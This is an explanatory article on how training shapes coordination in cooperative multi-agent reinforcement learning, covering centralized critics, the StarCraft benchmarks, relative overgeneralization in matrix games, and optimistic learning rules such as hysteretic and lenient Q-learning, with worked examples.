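# How training supplies coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning

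## What is trained when several agents learn together?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have applied MARL to warehouse robots, units in strategy games and, more recently, groups of language models.

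In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents have a common goal, and some rewards arrive only if several agents act together. A joint strategy is a combination of behaviors that earns a reward only if enough agents carry out their part. Agents that learn separately often never find good joint strategies. Whether agents find them depends a great deal on what the training procedure shares among them.

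### What a single agent learns

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Usually the agent cannot see the whole state of the environment, only an observation of part of it, so the policy works from the history of what the agent has observed and done:

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)$$

Agent $i$ draws its action $a_i$ from a probability distribution $\pi_i$ that depends on its own history $h_i$. In practice $\pi_i$ is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

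A value function gives the reward that an agent can expect from some point onward if it keeps to its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h_t = h \,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The Q-value $Q(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. An agent with good Q-values needs no separate policy because it can pick the action with the highest Q-value, as in Q-learning.

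Policy gradient methods change the policy directly. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, plays out an episode, adds up the reward $G_t$ that followed each action, and then moves the policy's weights $\psi$:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_{\psi} \log \pi_{\psi}(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $G_t$ scales the update (most code leaves out a further discount factor here). $G_t$ is noisy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains that subtracting a baseline can reduce this noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

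A critic takes this further. It is a learned estimate $\hat V$ of the value function that serves to judge actions during training, and in place of the whole return $G_t$ the update uses the critic's surprise at a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$$

Suppose the critic's estimate was 4 before the action, the action brought a reward of 1, and the estimate is 6 afterwards. With $\gamma = 1$ the surprise is +3, so the action becomes more likely. The critic is not used after training, because the agent acts from its policy alone. The critic can therefore use information that the agents will not have when they act, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

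### One reward for the whole team

The standard model of the cooperative problem has an ungainly name, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step every agent chooses an action from its own history, all at the same moment. The list of their choices is the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The environment moves to a new state that depends on the joint action, each agent receives a new observation of its own, and the team receives a single reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, the same number for everyone. The agents' common objective, in the notation of *Coordination Matters* (2026), is the expected discounted team return:

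$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Two features of this set-up cause most of the difficulty. First, an agent can't use what only another agent has observed, so it must act on a partial view and guess the rest. This greatly increases the worst-case time needed to find an optimal solution, which grows polynomially with problem size for a fully observable single-agent problem but is, in Amato's words, "essentially doubly exponential" for a Dec-POMDP. Second, a team reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed. If four robots lift a crate while a fifth stands idle, all five receive the same reward, and the learning algorithm has to work out each robot's contribution, a problem known as credit assignment.

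If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all agents have identical rewards. When rewards differ, the group has no single quantity to maximize, so researchers usually look for equilibria, which are joint policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Agents may still benefit from cooperating, but what helps one agent no longer necessarily helps the others.

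### Three ways to organize the learning

The most direct approach is to treat the team as one large agent. A central controller receives every observation and chooses the joint action, so any single-agent algorithm can train it. This allows the widest range of joint strategies, since each agent's action can depend on what all of them have seen. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have $10^5 = 100{,}000$ joint actions at every step, whereas five separate policies need only 50 action probabilities in total. Ten such agents have ten billion joint actions. The number of possible joint observations grows in the same way.

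Agents can avoid the multiplication by choosing actions in sequence, with each choice conditioned on the earlier ones. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a 2022 method that Amato describes, does this and has to evaluate only 50 options, compared with 100,000 under full enumeration. But each agent must know what the earlier agents chose, so the team still needs a central controller or communication whenever it acts.

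Training a central controller and then splitting it into separate agents is not easy either. Amato counts the deterministic policies for four agents with four actions, five observations and a history of ten steps. There are about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ decentralized policies, while the number of centralized policies is a power of ten whose exponent has 29 digits. Most centralized policies therefore have no exact equivalent among agents that act on their own observations.

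In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and actions and the team reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This takes little compute, scales to many agents, and is the only option when agents must learn in the field with no common training phase. However, the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, a problem called nonstationarity, so a value estimate based on their earlier behavior may now be wrong.

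Independent learners can still improve the team's return. Peshkin and colleagues proved in 2000 that if all agents follow policy gradients at the same time and on the same episodes, their separate updates amount to gradient ascent on that return, and they converge to a local optimum. A local optimum can be a poor one, though. In the button game, the team earns 10 if everyone presses a button but loses 5 if only some do. Agents can settle on waiting because pressing scores badly while their partners are still experimenting. This failure is called relative overgeneralization.

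Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) lies between the two. The training algorithm may use everything, including all observations, all actions and the true state if a simulator provides it, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. In the most common form, each policy uses local information, while the critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ takes the global state and all agents' actions as input. The developer discards the critic after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CTDE the dominant paradigm for cooperative MARL and describes it as a design principle rather than a single algorithm.

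To Amato's knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE, and he applies the term to any method that uses information or coordination during learning that is unavailable afterwards. By that standard, agents that learn "independently" but share one network count as CTDE. Knowing exactly what a method shares is therefore more informative than knowing which of the three categories it falls into.

### Where a training loop can link agents

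The minimal link between agents is a team reward, which makes each agent's learning depend on the others' behavior even if they share nothing else. A developer can also link them through the critic or value function, either by giving it every agent's observations and actions or by computing the team's value from one function per agent. With parameter sharing, all agents use one network trained on every agent's experience, and they behave differently only because they receive different observations or index numbers as input.

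Agents can also coordinate their exploration. Normally each agent tries unusual actions at random and independently, so several agents are unlikely to try the right ones at the same time. MAVEN, a method from 2019, draws one random variable at the start of each episode and conditions every agent's Q-values on it, so the whole team explores one joint strategy until the episode ends.

Developers also choose which partners an agent trains with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) defines self-play as training and evaluating the same agents together. A developer can instead rotate the partners or draw them from a larger population, so a policy must work with more than one kind of teammate.

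Unlike all of these, a communication channel normally stays open after training. Agents can already signal through actions that others observe. An explicit channel adds messages, sometimes with a penalty for sending them, and the agents may have to learn what to send, when, and to whom. If communication is instantaneous, noiseless and carries no penalty, the best policy in theory is to share every observation at every step, which turns the decentralized problem back into joint control. Real channels have limits, and sharing everything soon becomes intractable.

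### The StarCraft benchmark

Much of the evidence on these links from before 2025 comes from SMAC, a benchmark that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. It uses only the battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, without the economy or base-building. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's own scripted program controls the enemy. The number of possible actions per agent ranges from 7 to 70 across the 14 scenarios. An agent can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, and it cannot tell a teammate beyond its sight from a dead one. Information about the whole map is available only during training, so the benchmark fits CTDE exactly.

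Units have to coordinate to win. They should concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, firing no more shots than are needed to kill it. In the corridor scenario, six units have to block a narrow passage to keep twenty-four attackers from surrounding them.

Under the default reward, however, a team earns points before it wins. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) lists the values as the damage done to enemies at each step, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. A unit that hits an enemy by chance thus immediately earns the team a small reward. SMAC also has a sparse option, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Samvelyan and colleagues recommended the default to keep comparisons fair. Success under the default reward is therefore weaker evidence about tasks in which partial cooperation earns nothing or reduces the reward, as in the button game.

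*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) describes SMAC as the de facto standard for evaluating MARL, though its weaknesses were already known by then. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) observed that if a battle always begins the same way and involves no chance, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal and the agents don't need to observe anything. They tested how close SMAC comes to this by training agents whose only inputs were the time step and their own identity number. They used two training algorithms, MAPPO, a policy gradient method with a centralized critic, and QMIX, which uses value factorization.

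Overall, these blindfolded agents did significantly worse than normal ones, but on several maps there was no visible difference, and on others they still won often. They failed entirely on only four maps, including corridor. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the state and the observations and tried to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's value from the time step alone. The error was 5 to 10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%.

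The blindfolded agents could see neither one another nor the enemy, yet they won battles that Samvelyan and colleagues had designed to require techniques such as focused fire. All their coordination must have come from training, which still had access to the full state. SMAC is therefore fairly good evidence that training can give separate agents a joint strategy, but much weaker evidence that the agents can coordinate from local information in situations they did not encounter in training.

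The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the units on each team and their starting positions, and gives different unit types different sight and attack ranges. Blindfolded agents learned no good policy on any of its maps. MAPPO performed almost identically to IPPO, the variant in which each agent has its own critic, and Ellis and colleagues took this as a sign that the centralized state added little. But the comparison used three training runs per method, and Amato notes that standard IPPO code shares weights among the agents, so they are often only partly independent. In a harder version of SMACv2, only the first agent to spot an enemy can keep seeing it. Normally trained teams struggled to reach even modest win rates under this restriction, though they came close to solving some of the same battles when every agent could see every enemy in range.

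A newer check complicates the picture. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO, without shared weights, on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Agents with memory did reliably better than agents without it in only 16 of them. Yet those 16 include all twelve maps from SMAX, a simulator modeled on SMAC, so on these maps at least the agents gained something from their history. (Memory might help partly because it lets a network keep count of the time step, which is all that the blindfolded agents had.)

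Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's action predicts another's at the same moment, beyond what their current observations explain. They found this coupling on four of the nine maps in the original style and none of the three in the SMACv2 style. One agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions on two thirds of the maps in each group, so the redesign may not have achieved its designers' aim of making hidden information matter more. This finding is tentative because the newer group has only three maps. It also describes only the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learn, and other policies may also win.

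## Why do agents that learn independently miss rewards that need joint action?

In the button game, each of $n$ agents either presses a button or waits, and all of them choose at the same time. The team gets 10 if every agent presses, gets 1 if none do, and loses 5 if only some do. All pressing and all waiting are both equilibria, because if one agent deviates from either, the team loses 5.

Suppose each of the other agents presses with probability $p$. An agent that presses earns 10 if the other $n-1$ agents press too, and −5 otherwise. An agent that waits earns 1 if all the others wait, and −5 otherwise. The average rewards are therefore

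$$Q(\text{press}) = 15p^{\,n-1} - 5, \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = 6(1-p)^{n-1} - 5$$

Pressing is better only if $15p^{\,n-1}$ exceeds $6(1-p)^{n-1}$. This requires $p$ to be above 0.286 for two agents and above 0.443 for five. The threshold approaches one half as the team grows.

If the agents start below the threshold, each learns to press less often, which makes pressing an even worse choice for the others, and the team ends up waiting. If they start above it, each learns to press more often, and the team ends up pressing. The starting policy therefore decides the outcome. With the same game and learning rule, five agents should learn to press if they begin by pressing half the time, but to wait if they begin at 40%.

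This assumes that the agents estimate the averages accurately, which gets harder in larger teams. When five agents press half the time, pressing earns −4.06 on average and waiting earns −4.63, but individual rewards range from −5 to 10. With ten agents, the two averages differ by less than 0.02, so a few lucky or unlucky early attempts can determine whether the team learns to press or wait.

### Finding the reward and learning from it

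Two obstacles keep agents from pressing. The first is that they rarely find the reward. If five agents each try the button 5% of the time, all five press together about once in 3.2 million attempts. Some but not all of them press in about 23% of attempts, so the team takes hundreds of thousands of losses before its first success.

The other obstacle is that learning can favor the wrong action even if the agents find the reward often. Two agents that each press 5% of the time both press about once in 400 attempts, which is often enough for a training run. But an agent still averages −4.25 when it presses and 0.70 when it waits. More experience makes the agents' estimates of these averages more accurate, which strengthens their preference for waiting.

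The penalty for a partial press and the rarity of a joint press are independent obstacles. If a partial press gave a reward of 1, the same as waiting, pressing would never be the worse choice, and every update would either favor pressing or have no effect. But five agents that each press 5% of the time would still need 3.2 million attempts, on average, to see the reward of 10 for the first time. More exploration makes joint presses more common, but when partial presses are penalized, it corrects the direction of learning only if it takes the agents over the threshold.

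### Separate updates follow the joint gradient

One might suspect that the agents go wrong because each of them updates its policy alone. This can't be the reason for policy gradient methods, whose separate updates add up to gradient ascent on the team's return. The proof, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2001), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, takes only a few lines. When agents act on their own observations, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The weights $\psi_k$ of agent $k$ appear in only one term of this sum:

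$$\nabla_{\psi_k} \log \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \nabla_{\psi_k} \log \pi_k(a_k \mid h_k)$$

REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the return, and under a team reward all agents get the same return. So a central trainer that updates all the policies together makes exactly the same change to agent $k$'s policy as agent $k$ would make on its own.

In the button game, if everyone presses with probability $p$, the team's expected reward is

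$$J(p) = 15p^{\,n} + 6(1-p)^n - 5$$

For five agents this falls from 1 at $p = 0$ to about −4.4 at the threshold, then rises to 10 at $p = 1$. Gradient ascent goes uphill from wherever it starts, whether five programs compute the steps or one does, so centralizing the updates doesn't help by itself. The training loop has to change where the policies start, what the agents try, or how it evaluates their actions.

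Peshkin and colleagues also proved that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for this kind of learning. An equilibrium is strict if any lone deviation lowers the reward, as it does when all agents in the button game wait. (The converse fails: some local optima are not equilibria.)

Their own test game had a bad equilibrium that was not strict. One agent chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky branch, where the two agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. If the second agent chooses at random, the first does best to play safe, and then the second agent's choice no longer affects the reward. The sample run they plotted moved toward this outcome at first. But the probability of the risky branch never reached exactly zero, so the second agent still gained slightly by settling on one action, and eventually the risky branch became worthwhile.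 All ten runs ended with a reward close to 10. Agents in the button game can't escape this way, because when they nearly always wait, any small increase in pressing lowers the expected reward.

Local optima can be good. In a small simulated soccer game, the same algorithm produced two separate learners that passed effectively. When Peshkin and colleagues removed the pass action, results got significantly worse against two of three opponents. Independent PPO (IPPO) also did well on the StarCraft benchmark. Passing to a teammate or shooting at an enemy can earn a little reward before the whole team has learned its part, whereas in the button game four agents out of five earn the same −5 as one.

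### The climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, designed two games that researchers still use to study this problem. In both, two agents have three actions each and share one reward. The table below shows the rewards in the climbing game, with one agent's actions in the rows and its partner's in the columns. The last column gives each row's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

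| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A, but A has the worst average reward for the row agent, while C has the best average for both agents. Learners that start by exploring at random therefore soon play C together, for a reward of 5. The row agent then discovers that B earns 6 against a partner playing C, and switches. Now the partner also does better with B, so it switches too, and they stay there with a reward of 7. A would then be the better choice for an agent only if its partner played A more than 47% of the time and B the rest.

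The penalty game has two best joint actions, each worth 10, in opposite corners of the payoff table. If one agent aims for one corner and its partner aims for the other, they incur a penalty $k$. The middle action is worth 2 if both choose it, and every other combination earns nothing. With $k = -100$, each outer action averages −30 against a random partner, while the middle action averages 0.67. Claus and Boutilier expected agents to settle on the middle action almost every time with a penalty this large. In their simulations, agents were more likely to reach a best joint action as the penalty shrank.

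Claus and Boutilier also tested whether seeing a partner's actions helps an agent. An independent learner keeps one Q-value for each of its own actions, while a joint-action learner keeps one for every combination of the two agents' actions, nine in these games, and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. This made little difference. A joint-action learner has the reward of 10 in its table, but it still chooses by averaging over what its partner usually does, which gives roughly the same values that an independent learner estimates directly. Claus and Boutilier proved that both types eventually settle on an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time and meet a few standard conditions, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

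The extra information helped once agents used it differently. Each agent valued an action by the best reward it could bring with a cooperative partner, weighted by the estimated probability that the partner would cooperate. With this rule, agents reached a best joint action every time in a preliminary test on the penalty game. Without the weighting they did poorly, because the two agents could aim for different best joint actions.

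Later results on the same games were less uniform. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, found that ordinary Q-learning solved the penalty game with $k = -100$ in 97% of 500 trials, but the climbing game in only 16%. The 97% success rate depended on a carefully tuned schedule for reducing exploration, and they report that changing a single setting could turn success into failure. So agents are likely to fail when the actions they need score badly on average against random partners, but the result also depends on how the partners' randomness fades. A developer who doesn't know the best joint action in advance can't easily tell which schedule will find it.

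### Relative overgeneralization

Both games can produce relative overgeneralization, in which agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions score better with arbitrary partners. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the idea to Wiegand's 2004 work on cooperative coevolution. In that field, programs evolve the parts of a solution in separate populations and score each part by combining it with parts from the others. A part that fits moderately well with everything can then displace one that fits perfectly with a single counterpart. Panait, Luke and others later applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

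Independent learners can miss the best joint reward even when failed coordination carries no penalty. Wei and Luke give a game with three actions in which two agents earn 10 if both play the first action and nothing if only one does. The other two actions earn between 5 and 7 in any combination. With a partner that acts at random, the first action earns 3.3 on average and the third earns 4.3, so agents that choose by average reward drift toward the third action and a joint reward of 7.

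They also point out that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. For two agents this is easy to check. Suppose that each has only actions A and B and that both of them prefer B against a random partner, so that

$$R(B,A) + R(B,B) > R(A,A) + R(A,B)$$

$$R(A,B) + R(B,B) > R(A,A) + R(B,A)$$

Adding the two lines gives $R(B,B) > R(A,A)$, so B was the better joint action. With more than two agents, however, two actions can be enough for the better joint action to look worse to each agent. Suppose three agents earn 10 if all press, 1 if none does and 0 if only one does, but lose 20 if exactly two press. Against random partners, pressing averages −7.5 and waiting −4.75.

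The standard button game has the same penalty for every partial press, so agents that start by pressing half the time are safe on average. Only agents that start out mostly waiting are at risk. Starting at random is no longer safe when there are more ways to wait than to press. If agents can press, stand still or walk about, and the last two both count as waiting, a uniformly random agent presses only a third of the time, which is below the threshold for a team of five. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) give a similar example for two agents in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Cooperation there is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/5, but an agent choosing at random among three actions cooperates with probability 1/3. Agents in realistic tasks have many more actions, most of which do not contribute to any given joint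 strategy.

The same thing happens when actions are continuous, such as the force that a robot applies. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, showed that the policy gradient for agent $i$ depends on the value of its action averaged over what the other agents do:

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \int \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})\, da_{-i}$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. One test of this used a game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward surface has two peaks, a broad one worth 0 and a narrow one worth 10. The gradient leads to the broad peak from almost everywhere. MADDPG, a policy gradient method with a centralized critic, never reached the higher peak in 50 runs, while the method proposed in the same study reached it in 72% of runs. The proposed method explores many joint actions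 at first and gradually narrows down to the best, and each agent then carries out its own part. The 72% is weak evidence about harder tasks, because this is a single game with no sequence of decisions. MADDPG's failure is more informative, because the averaging took place even though its critic had access to both agents' actions.

### Five causes of failed coordination

Matignon and colleagues identify five difficulties for independent learners, which can occur together. One arises when several joint strategies are equally good, as in the penalty game, because each agent may choose its part of a different strategy. Another difficulty is nonstationarity. Rewards may also be random, so an agent can't tell whether a low reward came from bad luck or a partner's action.

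Exploration by partners causes problems even after the agents have found a good strategy. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one explores is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, this probability is 23% for five agents and 64% for twenty. An agent that adapts too quickly to a partner's exploration may abandon a good policy, which in turn disrupts the partner's learning.

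The last of the five is the shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed if some lone deviation from it earns less than the worst lone deviation from another joint action, which need not be an equilibrium. In the climbing game, a lone deviation can earn −30 when both agents play A, but never less than 0 when both play C. C therefore shadows A, although C is not an equilibrium. In the button game, a lone deviation from either equilibrium earns −5, so neither shadows the other. This again shows that the button game's trap lies in the starting policy.

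### Discounting the outcomes that partners spoil

Several learning rules keep the agents independent but give less weight to bad outcomes, on the theory that a partner probably caused them. The most extreme is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000. An agent raises its estimate for an action when it sees a better result and never lowers it:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{\, Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u) \right\}$$

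Each agent's estimate of an action's value becomes the best result seen so far. To keep agents from combining actions from different, equally good strategies, each agent sticks with its current action until another has a strictly higher value. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds an optimal joint policy in cooperative games with no randomness if every agent observes the full state.

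In the button game, agents using distributed Q-learning need only one joint success to keep pressing, because they all value pressing at 10 from then on. But the algorithm doesn't make the first success more likely. Five agents that each press 5% of the time still need about 3.2 million attempts on average to reach it.

Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ when a result is better than the estimate and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it is worse. In the two-agent button game with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, if the partner presses 5% of the time, the estimate for pressing settles near 0.17. That is far above its true average of −4.25 but still below the estimate for waiting, which settles near 0.97. If $\beta$ is 0.005 instead, the estimate for pressing settles near 2.7 and exceeds the one for waiting. How far this rule lowers the threshold depends on the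 ratio of the two rates, and a developer has to guess which ratio lowers it enough.

Lenient learning begins by ignoring most bad outcomes and gradually starts counting them. In Wei and Luke's version, LMRL2, each action has a temperature $T$ that falls by 0.5% whenever the agent chooses it. A result below the current estimate changes the estimate only with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)}$$

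With $\theta = 1$ and the default starting temperature of 50, the agent learns from 2% of an action's bad results at first and from 63% after choosing that action about 780 times. The idea is that partners make most of their mistakes early.

Matignon and colleagues compared several such rules. The table below shows how often the agents ended up with the best joint action in 500 trials, with settings tuned for each method. Recursive FMQ, in the last row, mixes the best and the average result for an action, and gives the best more weight if it recurs often. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

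| Learning rule | Penalty game, $k=-100$ | Climbing game | Climbing, some random rewards | Climbing, all rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

### Why random rewards mislead optimistic agents

In the version with some random rewards, both agents playing B earn 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so A, which earns 11, remains the better choice. But a distributed learner remembers the 14 and treats every 0 as its partner's mistake, even though the partner also played B and the 0 came from chance.

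The same problem can arise in the button game. Suppose that joint waiting pays 12 once in twelve attempts and nothing otherwise, so its average is still 1. A distributed learner comes to value waiting at 12 and never prefers to press, even after a joint success. An agent that sees only its own action and the reward can't tell from a single attempt whether a low reward came from bad luck or from its partner's action, so any rule that discounts low rewards from one cause also discounts those from the other.

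Lenient learners are supposed to escape because they count more of the bad results later on. In Wei and Luke's tests on twelve games, LMRL2 was in the top-ranked group more often than any of six rival methods, though no method completely solved the climbing game with all rewards random. They describe LMRL2 as easy to tune, since usually only $\theta$ needs adjusting. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, object that lenient methods have too many settings to be practical in complex environments. Wei and Luke's own tests give this objection some support, because they used a far higher $\theta$ for the climbing game with fixed rewards than for the one with random rewards. Choosing even this one setting therefore requires some knowledge of how random the task is.

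Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to distinguish bad luck from bad coordination by the size of the loss. For each important choice, such as which tool to pick up, an agent keeps an estimate of the range of rewards the team gets when it coordinates. The lower end of the range starts at the highest reward seen and slowly moves down, but only after episodes with rewards close to that highest reward. The agent leaves episodes with rewards below the range out of its training data. It learns from both good and bad results within the range, so its averages still reflect ordinary luck. This works if failed coordination lowers the reward more than the worst luck of a coordinated team does. Someone must also specify which choices need ranges, which Palmer and colleagues did by hand.

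Palmer and colleagues tested it in the Apprentice Firemen Game, a climbing game spread over many steps. Two agents move through a grid, pick up one piece of equipment each, and then meet at a fire. They earn 0.8 for two explosive devices, 0.6 for two fire extinguishers and 0.4 for two fire blankets, but lose 1 for combining an explosive device with an extinguisher. Each agent learns with its own neural network. The agents can see each other choose equipment in one of the two layouts but not in the other. The researchers trained each method 30 times per setting.

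With fixed rewards, agents that discounted bad outcomes enough mostly learned to pick the explosives, while hysteretic agents that gave bad results 90% of the normal weight tended toward the blankets. Hysteretic agents with a weight of 50% had also done well, but they chose extinguishers more often when two extinguishers gave a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and nothing otherwise. Lenient agents coped with this change, but they struggled when they were out of sight and all rewards were random, and they had only limited success when ten wandering civilians blocked their way. Agents with the new method mostly ended up choosing the explosives in every setting, except in a couple of runs where they were out of sight and all rewards were random.

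The lenient agents kept a separate temperature for each combination of observation and action. This causes no trouble in small tables, but Palmer and colleagues estimated that there were more than 16 million combinations here, even without the civilians. Temperatures that fell slowly were still falling after 10,000 episodes. If they fell quickly, the agents began to count bad outcomes while their partners were still making mistakes, and relative overgeneralization returned.

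MaxMax Q-learning, a more recent optimistic method from Zhu and colleagues, estimates the range of states that could follow an action, samples states from that range, and learns from the most valuable one. In their tests, it often did better than earlier optimistic methods, which fell short on tasks with strong relative overgeneralization. But they derived it for environments without randomness, where distributed Q-learning already had a guarantee.

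Whether the firemen could see each other's choices also affected the results. In the layout where they could, hysteretic agents that gave bad results 70% or 90% of the normal weight often reached nearly the best reward, but only two runs did when they couldn't. An agent that has seen its partner take an explosive device no longer has to average over everything the partner might have picked.

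## What does a critic that sees all agents add?

During training, a centralized critic sees every agent's actions, like the firemen who could see each other's choices. It can assign different values to a joint press and a lone press even if each agent sees only its own button, so it seems natural to expect agents trained this way to coordinate better. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, reported that a centralized critic makes coordinated behavior easier to learn, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) still describes the critic's access to other agents' actions as critical when the environment keeps changing. Whether the critic improves coordination depends on how much of its information reaches the agents' policies.

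### MADDPG

Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG, in which every agent has its own policy and critic. The policy $\mu_i$ turns the agent's observation directly into an action, such as the direction and force of a movement. The critic $Q_i$ receives the observations $\mathbf{x}$ and the actions of all agents, and estimates the future reward of agent $i$. Each critic learns from its own agent's reward, so the method also works when agents compete.

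During training, the agents act with some random noise, and a replay buffer stores up to a million steps of their experience. The algorithm repeatedly draws old steps from this buffer. It moves each critic's estimate toward the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next step, on the assumption that all agents then follow slightly delayed copies of their current policies. Then it adjusts the weights $\psi_i$ of each policy:

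$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_{\psi_i}\, \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the buffer and $o_i$ is agent $i$'s own observation. The last factor, which is all the policy gets from the critic, is the slope of the critic's estimate as agent $i$ varies its action and the others' recorded actions stay fixed. If a slightly harder push would raise the estimate, the policy learns to push slightly harder.

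The main argument for this design is that the critic avoids the nonstationarity that independent learners face. The next state depends on the joint action, regardless of which policies chose it, so the environment is stationary for a critic that receives all the actions. Lowe and colleagues also worried about noise in larger teams. Suppose $N$ agents each press half the time and only a joint press is rewarded. A single attempt is then rewarded, and so provides useful information, with probability $0.5^N$.

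In the clearest test by Lowe and colleagues, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there but can learn the target only from the speaker's messages. MADDPG agents reached the target 84% of the time. Four other methods failed, including DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. Their listeners ignored the messages and moved to the middle of the landmarks. The researchers suspected that a speaker often sent the right message but lost reward because the listener went the wrong way. Ordinary policy gradients could learn a one-step version of the task.

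MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many later methods adopted its centralized critic.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used a centralized critic for credit assignment. Their method, COMA, has one critic for the team, which estimates the value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ of a joint action. For each agent, the algorithm compares this value with the average over the actions that the agent could have taken instead, while its partners' actions stay the same:

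$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i})$$

The difference $A_i$ is an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. It replaces the return in the policy gradient. If four robots lift a crate and no action by a fifth could have changed the outcome, the fifth robot's advantage is zero even though it receives the full team reward.

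In the two-agent button game, suppose each agent presses 5% of the time and the critic is perfect. If the partner presses, the agent's average over its own two actions is $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times (-5) = -4.25$. If the partner waits, the average is $0.05 \times (-5) + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.70$.

| Agent | Partner | Value | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | 10 | −4.25 | 14.25 |
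| Wait | Press | −5 | −4.25 | −0.75 |
| Press | Wait | −5 | 0.70 | −5.70 |
| Wait | Wait | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Pressing has a large positive advantage when the partner presses too. But the partner waits 95% of the time, so the average advantage is −4.70 for pressing and 0.25 for waiting, and the agent learns to wait.

A network with one output for every joint action would be huge, so COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for each action of the agent it is evaluating. It also receives the global state and that agent's observation. The policies receive only local observations.

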